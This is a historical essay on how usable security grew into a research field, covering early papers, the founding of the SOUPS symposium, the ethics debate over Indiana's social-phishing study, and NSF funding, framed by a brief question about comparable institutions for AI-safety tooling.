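# How usable security became an established field, and whether AI safety has equivalent institutions for developers

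## Usable security before it had institutions, 1975–2002

Usable security is research and design that make security and privacy protections work for the people who must use them. Researchers study how people use and misunderstand protections such as passwords, warnings and encryption, and how they get round them when they obstruct another task. Designers try to build protections that still work when people behave in these ways. Many researchers now call the subject human-centred security. It has had an annual meeting, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), since 2005, as well as public funding and specialist teams inside the companies that make browsers and phones. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, now raises similar questions about whether programmers can correctly use the software for testing AI systems for harmful behaviour or limiting that behaviour,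 and whether any institution is responsible for making such software usable.

In *When Security Gets in the Way*, the design researcher Don Norman describes a computer that lacked essential security patches. Constant warnings about links and pop-up windows had frightened its user so much that he refused every request the machine made, including requests to install the patches. Norman thought this sensible, since even experts sometimes fail to tell a genuine request from a fake. Other people click through every warning to get back to work. In both cases, people give the same response to every warning, so the warnings no longer protect them. Usable-security researchers look for the fault in the warnings instead of blaming the user, as a security engineer of the old school would.

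### The early texts

Histories of usable security usually begin with *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It listed eight principles for designing the mechanisms that decide which user of a shared computer may read or change what. Most are technical, such as keeping the mechanism small, checking every access, and refusing access unless a rule permits it. Under the last principle, "psychological acceptability", the interface should be easy enough that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly", and the mechanism should match the user's own picture of what he wants protected. A user who has to translate that picture into a very different notation will make errors. For example, a manager who wants his team but not the contractors to read a file, and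 has to express this as a string of permission codes, will sometimes get the string wrong.

This meant that some security failures could be predicted from a system's design, before anyone had been careless. But Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only three sentences about the principle, offered no way to measure acceptability, and did not study users. They also said that their principles were not absolute rules and that they "serve best as warnings".

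In *User-Centered Security* (1996), Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon of the Open Group Research Institute wrote that least privilege and fail-safe defaults, two other items on the 1975 list, had become standards in the security literature, while very few people had worked on user-friendly security. They found only two published studies since 1985 that applied usability testing to a secure system. In one, Mosteller and Ballas logged the error messages in each user's session and saw that the pattern of errors did not change as people gained experience, which suggests that practice may not make up for poor design. In the other, Clare-Marie Karat's team put a security application through mock-ups and repeated rounds of testing, and met the usability target it had set. Zurko and Simon concluded that secure software responds to usability work about as well as other software does, but the two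 studies, which they called "datapoints", are limited evidence for that.

What they added was a name and a programme. "User-centered security" meant security models, mechanisms, systems and software with "usability as a primary motivation or goal". They saw three ways to go about it:

- test secure systems with the methods that usability engineers already had, such as watching people attempt set tasks in a laboratory;
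- add security to software that people already found easy, such as programs for shared work;
- start the design of a security system from its users' needs.

They thought the most promising approach was to start with users' needs, and they already counted application programmers and system administrators as users. One of their examples was the default access for new files. Unix let a person set it once per session, so someone who moved from public to private work had to remember to change it. Multics and VMS, two other operating systems, attached the default to the directory, so each new file got the protection set for the directory it was created in.

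Zurko and Simon also tried to build such a system, with partial success. Their six-month prototype, MAP, started from access control lists, which record who may do what with each file. MAP let people label groups of files and write rules about the labels, on the theory that rules are closer to how an organisation states its policy. The rules were flexible, but they overlapped and applied to files according to their location in the file tree, regardless of content. This made it hard to tell which rules governed a given file, and the web forms for entering rules offered no overview. Although usability was their stated goal, Zurko and Simon themselves judged that the effect of MAP's protections was often obscure. They reported no trial with users.

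*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) added evidence from users. The cost of resetting passwords at a technology company, called "Organization A" in the article, prompted the study. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from that company's employees and the rest from people in organisations around the world. They then held 30 semi-structured interviews at Organization A and at a construction company, Organization B. They analysed the material using grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers build categories from what people report instead of testing a hypothesis.

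The interviews suggested that bad password habits came from the rules, not from the carelessness that security staff had tended to blame. Employees who had to change a password every month wrote it down or used a numbered series such as name1, name2, name3. Organization A required individual passwords for group work, where employees wanted shared ones, while staff at Organization B objected to using a group password for personal material such as email. Few people knew how password cracking works. One employee thought his wife's maiden name was safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, evidently picturing a person guessing rather than a program working through a dictionary. Security departments told users little, following the military principle that people should know only what they need to know. Adams and Sasse described a vicious circle in which users work around a burdensome rule,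 the department takes this as proof that users are insecure by nature, and it brings in a stricter rule.

Half of the 139 questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to all of them. The claim that the rules caused the behaviour rests mainly on people's explanations of their own conduct, which may be excuses. Adams and Sasse offered one contrast between companies. At Organization B, where security was lax and the threats were obvious, staff were exemplary with their own passwords. This is evidence against the idea that users never care, but the two companies were in different trades and differed in too many ways to settle the question.

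One early reader liked the article but complained in *Securing User Passwords*, a letter to the magazine that had published it, that Adams and Sasse had given no recipe for passwords that are both easy to remember and hard to crack. They had asked how much a company can reasonably demand of its employees' memories, while he wanted a better way to meet that demand.

### Why this was not yet a field

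The texts appeared in scattered places. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, a general engineering journal. Karat presented a study at the 1989 meeting of the Human Factors Society, as did Mosteller and Ballas. Zurko and Simon presented theirs at the New Security Paradigms Workshop, which began in 1992 as a workshop on impossible problems in computer security. By 1996, according to an IEEE report on that year's meeting, the workshop had come to favour "very recent, unfinished ideas". *Making Passwords Secure and Usable*, an earlier password study by Adams, Sasse and Lunt (1997), appeared at a conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people work with computers. The 1999 article appeared in a magazine for computing professionals in general. The best-known early paper, Whitten and Tygar's 1999 study of why people could not manage the encryption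 program PGP, appeared at a security conference.

The papers' openings reflect this scatter, because they describe how little attention the subject had received, whereas researchers in an established field have a literature to start from. In 1996 Zurko and Simon hoped to "revive" a neglected subject. In 1997 Adams, Sasse and Lunt opened by observing that researchers had rarely investigated the usability of password mechanisms, and Adams and Sasse opened with the same observation two years later.

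The two communities also differed in method. Zurko and Simon traced the habits of security research to its military origins. Armed forces select and train people to follow even onerous procedures, so early secure systems were under little pressure to be easy to use, and researchers prized mathematical rigour. A proof can establish that a mechanism enforces a given policy, but researchers have to watch administrators work to find out whether they enter the policies they intend. Zurko described a "cultural conflict" in slides also titled *User-Centered Security*, which she prepared for a network security symposium in February 1999. For the user-centred side, she quoted Karat's "User's Bill of Rights", under which any trouble in using a system is the system's fault. In *Security and the User*, the abstract for a panel that included Zurko, Treese gave the security side's axiom that users are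 the weakest link, but said that most security work had still gone into technology.

HCI researchers could not apply their usual methods to security unchanged. The *HCI & Security Systems Workshop Summary*, from a 2003 meeting of the two communities, lists difficulties peculiar to security. Nobody can observe success, because it is an attack that did not happen. Security is almost always a secondary task, so a test that asks people to concentrate on it misrepresents their ordinary behaviour. The design also has to withstand an adversary, whereas a usability test of a word processor, for example, does not involve one. The summary also notes that security people like mathematical proofs and that this area has none.

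Shared reviewers are harder to document, so this point is an inference from the venues. The security and HCI communities had no regular joint meeting, so there was presumably no standing committee of referees competent in both fields. A security referee could judge whether a paper addressed the right attacker but might not know whether 30 interviews were enough, and an HCI referee would have had the opposite problem.

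Usable security also had no dedicated source of money. The US National Science Foundation had funded some cryptography, but its Trusted Computing programme of 2001 was its first direct move into what people now call cybersecurity, according to Carl Landwehr, the programme's first director (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023, *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)*). The Department of Defense had funded MAP, and its research agency ARPA funded the successor project, but these grants were for building authorisation software and gave no one a reason to set up a usable security laboratory.

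### Follow-on work and three grades of evidence

Follow-on work is later research, product change or official guidance that builds on an earlier finding. This influence is hard to establish, because a symposium, a grant programme or a company team may come before a change without contributing to it. Evidence that it did contribute comes in three grades: order in time, a documented link, and a comparison that suggests what would have happened otherwise.

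In an invented example, a symposium publishes a study in 2010 showing that people open dangerous attachments because the warning in their mail program does not name the sender. In 2012 the maker of one such program, Larkmail, adds the sender's name to its warning. If that is all anyone knows, the only evidence that the study influenced Larkmail is that it came first. That is equally consistent with Larkmail's engineers having read the study and with their having acted on customers' complaints without ever hearing of it.

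Suppose that Larkmail's release notes cite the study, that the company hired the researcher who ran it, or that the engineer responsible for the fix has said publicly that she got the idea from it. Each of these is a documented link, meaning a citation, grant, hire or first-hand statement that ties the institution to the later work. A documented link is evidence of contact, but Larkmail might have fixed the warning anyway. Both parties also have some reason to overstate the study's role, since the researcher gains influence and the company looks well informed.

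Suppose that five mail programs had the same bad warning in 2010. Two of the makers, including Larkmail, sent engineers to the symposium, and both changed the warning within two years. The other three sent nobody and kept the old text until 2018. This would suggest that Larkmail would have made the change years later without the symposium. It wouldn't prove it, because companies that send engineers to such a meeting may be more likely to fix their warnings anyway. The comparison would be much stronger if the symposium had been oversubscribed and had assigned places by lottery. A trial in which Larkmail shows the old warning to half its users and the new one to the other half would be useful for measuring whether the new warning works, but it wouldn't show whether the symposium led to the change.

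Claims about who started usable security rest mostly on which work came first. USENIX's page for the 2024 panel *Reflecting on Twenty Years of Usable Privacy and Security* credits Zurko with defining the field of user-centred security in 1996. The Internet Society (2017) says papers such as Adams and Sasse's launched the field. Nobody can test which account is right, because there is no second research community that developed without these papers.

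Some links are documented, but they vary in strength. Zurko and Simon cited Saltzer and Schroeder as the source of a principle that others had neglected, so the citation is as much evidence of a gap as of influence. Adams and Sasse reported that Organization A, in response to one of their findings, had decided to give employees with many passwords a single sign-on, and that its security and human-factors groups were working together on password design. This is the researchers' own account of their influence, and it records a decision rather than a finished change. The link to the later institutions is firmer, because the organisers of SOUPS reprinted Adams and Sasse's paper as chapter 32 of a reference book on security and usability that they put together in 2005.

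## From workshops to an annual symposium, 2003–2008

CPS-VO's *Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS 2005)* begins its account of the symposium's origins with a one-day workshop on 6 April 2003 in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, held during CHI, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. Andrew Patrick and Scott Flinn of the National Research Council of Canada organised it with Chris Long of Carnegie Mellon University. According to CHI 2003's *Workshop on Human-Computer Interaction and Security Systems* (2003), they accepted 14 papers and let one author of each attend. Everyone had to read all the papers beforehand because each speaker would have only five minutes, plus at most five for questions. The organisers also asked participants to join a mailing list, HCISEC. Smith (2003), a security researcher who attended, reported in *Humans in the Loop* that the list already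 had five times as many subscribers as the workshop had participants.

Five of the thirteen presenters worked for companies: AT&T, IBM, the research laboratory PARC, the cash-machine maker NCR and the insurer State Farm. Some of the academic work also concerned business costs. Angela Sasse had studied the common rule that locks people out after three failed logins and makes them call a help desk. She found that in workplaces that already enforced strong passwords, allowing ten attempts substantially reduced costs without weakening security.

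The participants disagreed about fundamentals. Some repeated the security community's truism that a system becomes harder to use as it becomes more secure, which Ka-Ping Yee, then at Berkeley, denied. They also argued over whether better screens would be enough or the underlying technology needed rethinking, and whether formal methods, meaning mathematical specification and proof, could help at all. Yee challenged the idea that security means meeting a specification by pointing to the Melissa and Love Letter viruses, which had exploited no programming error. They spread because system software behaved as its designers intended but not as its users expected, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have stopped either virus.

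A larger workshop followed on 7–8 July 2004 at DIMACS, a centre for mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University. Lorrie Cranor, who had moved from AT&T Labs to Carnegie Mellon the previous December, chaired it. The programme in DIMACS (2004) lists slides from 26 speakers, five of them from companies. Seven of the 26 had presented at the Florida workshop or helped organise it. DIMACS also planned a third day for an invited working group to identify important problems and discuss future research.

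Participants in the Rutgers workshop asked for an event that combined refereed papers with informal discussion. They presumably also wanted credit for their work, because in computer science a refereed conference paper counts towards a career much as a journal article does, while a workshop talk counts for little. The organisers of SOUPS gave the participants' request as their reason for holding the symposium, and Cranor chaired both meetings.

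In 2005 Cranor and Simson Garfinkel also published *Security and Usability*, the collection that reprinted Adams and Sasse's article. O'Reilly's *Colophon*, its note on the editors, describes Cranor as director of Carnegie Mellon's usable security laboratory and Garfinkel as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with a recent doctorate from MIT. Newcomers could now find in one volume some of the work previously scattered across journals and proceedings.

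### The first SOUPS

The first Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security met at Carnegie Mellon on 6–8 July 2005. Cranor's laboratory organised it and CyLab, the university's security research institute, funded it, according to the call for papers in CERIAS's *CFP* (2005). *Report on Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS)* (Arshad and Reeder, 2005) describes CyLab as the main sponsor and a co-organiser.

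Mary Ellen Zurko, by then at IBM, chaired the committee that refereed the papers. Its twelve other members included Sasse and Clare-Marie Karat, two of the few people who had tested security software or interviewed its users before 2000. Alma Whitten, co-author of the PGP study and by then at Google, was also a member. Five of the twelve had taken part in the Florida workshop, and four worked for IBM, Google or PARC. The committee could judge both a paper's assumptions about attackers and its interviews with users.

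The meeting opened with tutorials in which specialists in each field taught the basics to those in the other. Garfinkel explained security to non-experts, including how a message digest serves as a fingerprint for a block of data, so that any change to the data can be detected. Jason Hong of Carnegie Mellon taught interface design, from paper prototypes to user tests. His example of bad design was the ticket machines on the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, which had a different set of instructions for each way of paying.

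Ten refereed papers followed. Reeder, one of the two editors of the conference report, noted which speakers had tested their ideas.

| Subject of the paper | Evidence from users, as presented |
|---|---|
| PassPoints: a password made of clicks on a photograph | Larger targets helped people remember their points; the choice of picture made no significant difference |
| CoPilot: coloured borders that mark suspicious email | Under the best conditions, 33% of users consistently resisted attack |
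| SPARCLE: a tool for writing privacy policies | Evaluation under way with people responsible for privacy in their organisations |
| Reno and Boise: sharing one's location by phone | In a two-week trial over Christmas, few people used the privacy features |
| Licence agreements and spyware | People did not read the agreements, even short and clear ones |
| Impromptu: a display of shared resources | None |
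| PRIME: ways to set privacy preferences | None |
| Dynamic Security Skins: personal images that expose fake websites | None |
| File-sharing settings that show what other people chose | None |
| Attacks on network-monitoring displays | None; a classification of attacks, with laboratory examples |

Eight of the ten papers presented new interfaces, and four of those eight included an evaluation. The licence study proposed no interface but did test people, so half the papers reported evidence from users. Reeder was counting from the talks, so the written papers may have contained more evaluations. The evaluations were hard to compare. One team measured how well people remembered a password and another measured how often they resisted an attack, and neither figure shows which design would prevent more harm.

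The papers that included user tests mostly reported discouraging results, which counts in their favour because a designer with only a prototype could not have learned them. Garfinkel and Robert Miller of MIT found that CoPilot significantly reduced people's susceptibility to some attacks, but two-thirds of users still fell for at least one even under the best conditions. Nathaniel Good's group at Berkeley concluded that money spent on better-written licence agreements would probably be wasted.

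The posters ranged from Polaris, a virus-protection system for Windows, to a survey of attitudes toward personal information on the web. Authors did not have to count a poster as a publication, so they could show unfinished work and still submit it elsewhere.

Most of the programme concerned ordinary users, but one panel discussed administrators, who run systems for other people. Stephen Chan, who had long experience of that work, gave three reasons why administrators prefer plain text to graphical tools. Graphical tools work poorly with large clusters of machines. They also reflect the designer's idea of the job, which may not match the administrator's. Finally, attackers keep changing their methods, and a script is quicker to change than an interface. On the same panel, Zurko argued that developers bear the most responsibility for security, because they come first in the software's life,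 and that administrators bear more than end users.

Arshad, the report's other editor, complained that there were few security researchers. Apart from Zurko, Chan and Gregory Conti, who gave the paper on network-monitoring displays, he had mostly heard HCI experts talking about security. He wanted the organizers to invite more security researchers to the next meeting.

### Attacking the participants

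Attendees kept returning to how to evaluate a security interface. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people notice fake email. If she tells participants what the study is about, they will look for fake email, which people don't normally do during a working day. If she gives them an invented account to protect, they may be careless because they have nothing to lose. If she attacks their real accounts without warning, their behaviour is genuine but they haven't consented to the experiment.

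One compromise is to deceive participants within a laboratory study. O'Gara (2019) describes how Cranor's laboratory may recruit people to test online video games and then trigger security warnings on the gaming sites to see what they do. The participants have at least agreed to be in a study, though not one about security warnings.

At a SOUPS panel called "When User Studies Attack", Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described an experiment that had gone further, reported in *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005). Phishing means impersonating someone trustworthy to try to get passwords or similar information. In April 2005 the team collected data on friendships from social networking sites and matched it with the university's address book. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that asked for a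 university username and password, though its address plainly did not belong to the university. The site checked each password against the university's real login service without storing it, so the researchers could count how many were genuine. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address.

In the control group, 15 of 94 students (16%) gave a valid password, compared with 349 of 487 (72%) when the message seemed to come from a friend. The 95% confidence intervals, 9–23% and 68–76%, are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Menczer told the SOUPS audience that the control figure was "one in seven", but the final count is closer to one in six. The site showed everyone who logged in a message saying that the server was busy and to try again later, and some students came back and entered their passwords more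 than 80 times.

The 72% is less reliable as an estimate of how often students in general would fall for such a message, because the team chose targets by how much usable information they had made public, aiming for typical phishing victims instead of typical students. The control figure may be high because even the stranger had a university address. A third version of the attack was meant to look like a message forwarded from a group of friends, but a coding error made it look like the recipient's own message. Although 53% of recipients still gave their passwords, that result is weak evidence of how well the intended attack would have worked.

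No laboratory study with informed participants could have produced these figures. The study therefore involved 1,731 people without their consent, 921 as targets and 810 as the friends the researchers impersonated. Some of those friends thought they had a computer virus and may have changed their passwords unnecessarily.

In the United States an institutional review board, a university's ethics committee for research on people, has to approve such work. The Indiana board exempted the collection of public data from oversight and gave the attack itself a full review. In slides for a talk on the experiment, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues list the four conditions for waiving consent:

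- the research poses no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without it;
- participants receive the relevant information afterwards.

The experiment easily meets the third condition, because warning the students would have defeated the test. Critics disputed the first two, arguing that the waiver itself violated the students' right to ethical treatment, that the experiment used students for the benefit of a wider community, and that it caused stress at the end of term. Robert Kraut, a member of Carnegie Mellon's review board, explained at SOUPS that a board compares a study's risks with those people face in daily life, and considers how likely a harm is as well as how bad. By that measure, one more fake email, with no password kept, is a small risk. The defence seems weaker for impersonating someone's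 friend, which was not then an everyday occurrence and involved a second person who had not consented either.

The reactions support both sides. The support centre received 30 complaints, equivalent to 1.7% of participants, and seven people asked the researchers to exclude their data. At the board's request, the team also set up an anonymous blog for feedback, which drew 440 posts in three days, most of them favourable. The team then closed it because of abusive posts, only some of which came from outsiders. But the low complaint rate is weak evidence that people did not mind. Hundreds of participants had given up their passwords, yet no one on the blog admitted to it, and people too embarrassed to admit it may also have been too embarrassed to complain.

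At the discussion session after the panel, Wendy Mackay pointed out that psychology students learn the rules for research on people during their doctorates, while computer science students usually do not. Cranor said she knew nothing about the rules when she came from industry, and that she and a student had severely cut back their first privacy study to fit what they believed the board would allow. Several people asked for guidelines written for usability and security research, and Cranor offered to use the SOUPS website to collect any that existed.

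One such guide, *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*, came from Indiana. Finn, a psychologist who had reviewed phishing experiments for a board, wrote it with Jakobsson, a co-author of the April study. They said they were drawing on those experiments, so the guide's link to Indiana's own experience is better documented than its link to the request at SOUPS. The argument over consent continued, and *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* later defended such studies, provided that researchers minimised risk and protected privacy, among other safeguards.

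Jagatic and colleagues also reported that the experiment quickly led Indiana University's IT policy and security offices to begin a campus campaign warning students that phishing could appear to come from friends. They suggested repeating the experiment to find out whether the advice worked. *Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) later tested training given to employees who clicked on fake emails. Many did not read the training, and across three trials many employees clicked on every link or on none.

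The Indiana study began as a project for Menczer's course on web mining, not at SOUPS, and its final version, *Social Phishing*, appeared in 2007 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. But SOUPS gave the team an early audience who faced the same problem. By December 2005 their draft cited two papers from the first SOUPS. It listed Dynamic Security Skins among the possible technical defences against phishing, and used the CoPilot study to caution that many users might remain vulnerable even if digitally signed email became common. Menczer would have known the CoPilot work, since both its authors had taken part in his panel.

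### The meetings to 2008

SOUPS returned to Pittsburgh in each of the next three summers. *Symposium On Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS)*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists Cranor as editor of all the proceedings in these years and the ACM, the main professional society for computing, as publisher. According to an attendee's post, thoughtcrumbs' *The "U" in SOUPS* (2006), the second meeting focused on phishing and passwords.

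Because the symposium met every year, researchers could present further work on the same project. The three IBM researchers behind SPARCLE were evaluating their policy tool in 2005, and dblp's *SOUPS 2006* lists their empirical study of how it parsed privacy rules written in ordinary language. Polaris was a poster at the first meeting and the subject of a usability study at the second. According to RankDBLP, two PassPoints researchers returned in 2007 with a new colleague to model which points people choose on a picture. Roger Dingledine led a discussion in 2005 about Tor, a network for anonymous browsing that then had only a command line. VLDB's *SOUPS 2007* includes an examination of Tor's interfaces by three other researchers.

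The later work on SPARCLE and PassPoints shares authors with the earlier papers, so the continuity is certain, but those teams would probably have continued their projects wherever they published. The later work on Polaris and Tor had different authors. That would be stronger evidence of the symposium's influence, but only the order of events links this work to the first SOUPS, and its authors may have come across both systems elsewhere.

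The same people appear repeatedly on the programmes and committees. Patrick helped to organise both early workshops, refereed for the first SOUPS and co-wrote a 2007 paper on attitudes to fingerprint readers. Yee, who had presented design guidelines in Florida, returned in 2006 with Passpet, a password manager designed to protect against phishing. Serge Egelman and Cynthia Kuo, both students at Carnegie Mellon, began as helpers. Egelman ran the discussion sessions in 2005 and Kuo took notes for the conference report, and RankDBLP's list for 2006 has both as authors of papers with Cranor. The security researchers Arshad had found missing also began to appear. Edward Felten contributed a study of how people manage passwords, and VLDB's *SOUPS 2006* lists Paul Karger on federal identity cards and Ross Anderson on home networks that run over power lines.

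Industry took part from the start, though mainly through its research laboratories. Only two of the ten papers in 2005 had authors from companies (IBM and Intel). Sun Microsystems staff led a discussion session that year, and in 2006 Shostack + Friends' *Usable Security* (2006) recommended notes on a panel about ending phishing, whose speakers included Diana Smetters of PARC. In spring 2007, someone forwarded the call for posters, SOUPS (2007), to a mailing list at the W3C, which sets web standards. People also moved between employers. Dirk Balfanz spoke at Rutgers in 2004 as a PARC researcher and at a USENIX workshop in 2008 as a Google researcher. Such a move brings knowledge into a company, but it does not show that either meeting influenced the hiring.

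SOUPS combined a meeting devoted to usable security with refereed publication, which its predecessors had not done. CHI had hosted a one-day workshop on the subject, without refereed proceedings. Security conferences had published refereed papers on usability, such as the one on PGP, but only occasionally, among papers on cryptography and network attacks. SOUPS put referees from both disciplines on one committee and published the papers they accepted in the ACM's digital library. It also made room for posters, teaching and a debate about ethics boards, and it met again the next year.

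Other usable security workshops soon followed. In a call for papers (*CFP*), Rachna Dhamija invited submissions to one to be held in February 2007 alongside a conference on financial cryptography. USENIX (2008), an association that runs systems and security conferences, held another in April 2008, chaired by Dhamija and Elizabeth Churchill of Yahoo. Zurko's contribution to that workshop was titled "Can We Create Standards from Usable Security Research?"

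The arguments over method spread to the security conferences. At the USENIX Security Symposium, Balfanz, Beznosov and colleagues (2006) held a panel, *Usable Security*, on what was right and wrong with research in the field. A year later, the programme of the IEEE (2007) security symposium included an evaluation of website authentication that also tested the effect of role playing, in which participants pretend that an account and its contents are theirs. One of its four authors was Dhamija, who had presented Dynamic Security Skins two years earlier without testing it.

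Over lunch in 2005, Reeder had wondered how anyone would evaluate SOUPS itself. His companions suggested the quality of submissions, citations of the papers, collaborations that grew out of the meeting, and attendance. All four measure a research community. They would not have shown whether a browser maker had redesigned a warning because one of its engineers heard a talk in Pittsburgh.

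## Research funding and the path to password guidelines, 2001–2026

Usable-security researchers need money to recruit participants, pay them and analyse what they do. US universities could apply for it to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. NSF's Trusted Computing programme of 2001 drew about 140 proposals, according to Landwehr and colleagues, and funded about 37 with just under $5 million, or around $135,000 each. Its replacement, Cyber Trust, had a budget of $25 million or more. Trustworthy Computing came next, and then Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), which in 2022 had more than 1,000 active awards worth nearly $400 million.

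These totals cover all security research, including cryptography, operating systems and networks, so only a fraction went to usable security. NSF's calls for proposals and award lists give a rough idea of how large that fraction was.

### What share went to usability

In its *Cyber Trust* call for 2004, NSF asked researchers to study technology together with the "policy, economic, institutional and usability factors" that affect whether people adopt it. It also conceded that designing usable controls for a complex system was still an art. But only one of the call's 24 sample research topics, comprehensible interfaces for managing trust and security, clearly belonged to usable security. Four years later, in *Cyber Trust (CT)*, NSF made usability part of its definition of cyber trust, alongside security, privacy, dependability and reliability.

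| Call | Expected budget for all of security | Expected awards | Place of usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Trust, 2004 | $30 million | 20 to 40 | A factor to study alongside technology; one of 24 sample topics |
| Cyber Trust, 2008 | $34 million | Up to 87 | Part of the definition of "cyber trust" |
| SaTC 2.0, from December 2024 | $60 million a year | About 75 | An example under one of five broad topics |

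The awards are better evidence than the calls, because an agency can mention usability in a call without funding it. NSF sorted 50 security awards from 2004 by subject. It put two under human-computer interfaces for security and three under presenting security to the average user, with one project under both, for a total of four. Juline Mills at Purdue University planned to study what leads visually impaired people to trust an online business. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned to design a form of access control that ordinary people could understand and to test it with children and others in an art museum. Robert LaRose at Michigan State University planned to survey 1,000 internet users about safe behaviour online and then test ways to change it. The fourth project, at DePaul University, concerned attacks on the algorithms that recommend products, a topic only loosely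 related to usable security.

That makes three or four projects out of 50. A broader count could add a large privacy project at Purdue and North Carolina State University, which included user-friendly interfaces among its many plans, and Adrian Perrig's work at Carnegie Mellon on networks of small sensors. Perrig wanted the engineers who build such networks to be able to secure them without being security experts, which would now count as developer-centred security. Usability accounted for 6% to 12% of the projects, depending on the count. Its share of the money was probably smaller, because none of these projects was a centre, and a centre could get $1–2 million a year while a single investigator could get at most $175,000.

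No comparable count exists for SaTC. At the programme's anniversary meeting in 2022, Apu Kapadia of Indiana University thanked NSF because SaTC had "wholeheartedly embraced human-centered security" when it began ten years earlier. He was speaking at NSF's own event for a community that depended on its grants, so his thanks are weak evidence of how much funding that community received. He was more specific about the effect on research, saying that NSF had encouraged computer scientists to work with social scientists and that the field's methods had improved so dramatically that he was scared to reread some of his early papers.

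CPS-VO's online directory *Usability* lists Trustworthy Computing and SaTC projects with that label. One studies how people with little training decide whether to click on a link in an email. Another studies what journalists and their sources need from secure communication tools, many of which are too cumbersome for them to use regularly. The label also covers a project on cryptography for organ donation, so counting labeled projects would overstate usable security's share.

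In 2022 NSF also announced $25.4 million for several large security and privacy projects. Nextgov's *NSF Invests $25.4M into Cybersecurity and Privacy Research Projects* (2022) reported that their aims included better privacy for marginalised populations. Researchers had already begun to study groups such as blind people and victims of domestic violence instead of an average user, and Kapadia had named this shift as the field's most recent milestone.

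### The calls of 2024–2026

The current call, NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, lists "usable security and privacy" as an example under the topic of human aspects. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million over four years. The call does not reserve money for any of its five topics, so a usability proposal competes with proposals on cryptography and hardware. A smaller NSF programme for protecting scientific computing reserves some awards for usability. NSF expects to make 12 to 20 awards in that programme, worth $8–12 million in all, including three to six for "Usable and Collaborative Security for Science".

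SaTC 2.0 dropped the Transition to Practice category, and NSF now suggests that researchers who mainly want to put results into use apply to other programmes. This matters because a laboratory that has tested a better warning may need more money to get a browser maker to adopt it. NSF's engineering directorate also left the programme, according to Wayne State University's *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation*.

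The clearest cut since then has been to education projects, which NSF had expected to receive about 15 of the 75 awards. In July 2025 it announced that it would stop accepting them, and it now directs applicants to other programmes, including one that combines scholarships in AI and cybersecurity. The research competition remains open. As updated on 5 October 2026, the federal listing, NSF (2024), gave the next target date as 25 January 2027 and still showed $60 million, subject to the availability of funds. NSF also terminated many grants across its programmes in the spring of 2025, including grants on misinformation, a subject SaTC had supported.

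### The Grand Challenges of 2003

NSF also paid for an attempt to decide what security research should achieve. In November 2003 nearly 50 specialists met for four days at Airlie House in Virginia. The resulting report, the Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006), set four goals:

- eliminate epidemic attacks, such as viruses and spam, by 2014;
- make large systems that society depends on, such as those for voting and medical records, trustworthy even though they attract attackers;
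- measure the risks of information systems, within ten years, as well as banks measure financial risk;
- give end users "security they can understand and privacy they can control".

The participants' later retrospective lists the goal for end users third, though it came last in the original report. Several people at Airlie House already worked on usable security. Angela Sasse and Simson Garfinkel attended, as did Scott Flinn, who had helped organise the Florida workshop that April. Doug Tygar, co-author of the PGP study, was on the organising committee. Carl Landwehr and Helen Gill of NSF, both programme officers for the 2004 Cyber Trust funding call, also attended.

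Their attendance is a documented link between the conference and the funder, but it probably doesn't explain the call's wording on usability. NSF set a deadline of 23 January 2004 for letters of intent for the largest projects, about two months after the conference, so its staff must have been drafting the call around the same time. The two documents may both reflect what the same people already believed.

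The goal for end users was also vaguer than the others. The organisers thought a grand challenge should have a deadline and define its own success, and two of the four goals did have deadlines. For end users, the report said only that researchers would have succeeded if society accepted its technology and users were in control. It would be possible to check in 2014 whether virus epidemics had stopped, but no date or measurement would show whether people understood their security. According to the report, researchers could also make only educated guesses about what future users would need.

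In 2023 the original participants met again online for six weeks to judge the results. They concluded in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* that there had been some progress for end users but that "the goal appears farther away than before". People now have many more kinds of connected device, and few can understand how to protect them, let alone do it. The participants thought AI might eventually simplify the task but would also add complexity.

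This was the opinion of a group of experts, who reported no measurements of what users understood in either year. They could be right even if design had improved. A family that had one computer with a confusing firewall in 2003 might own a dozen devices twenty years later and be worse off overall, even if each device had clearer settings. Many participants also said that none of the four challenges had been met, so usability had not done unusually badly.

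The participants could not say exactly how much influence their meeting had, but they believed it had affected three later documents: a 2005 report to the president on cybersecurity research, a government list of hard problems, and a 2007 study by the National Academies. Participants had helped produce all three, so the meeting has a documented link to other research agendas, though not to a product that became easier to use.

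They also praised the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy for moving responsibility from users to the companies that sell hardware and software. In 2003, they had proposed a different solution. If a vendor installs security updates automatically, for example, its customers no longer need to understand updates. Some of Kapadia's colleagues wanted designers to make systems secure and do away with warnings, but he argued that no design can remove every risk, so people will still need information to make some decisions themselves.

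### A laboratory, a company and two government programmes

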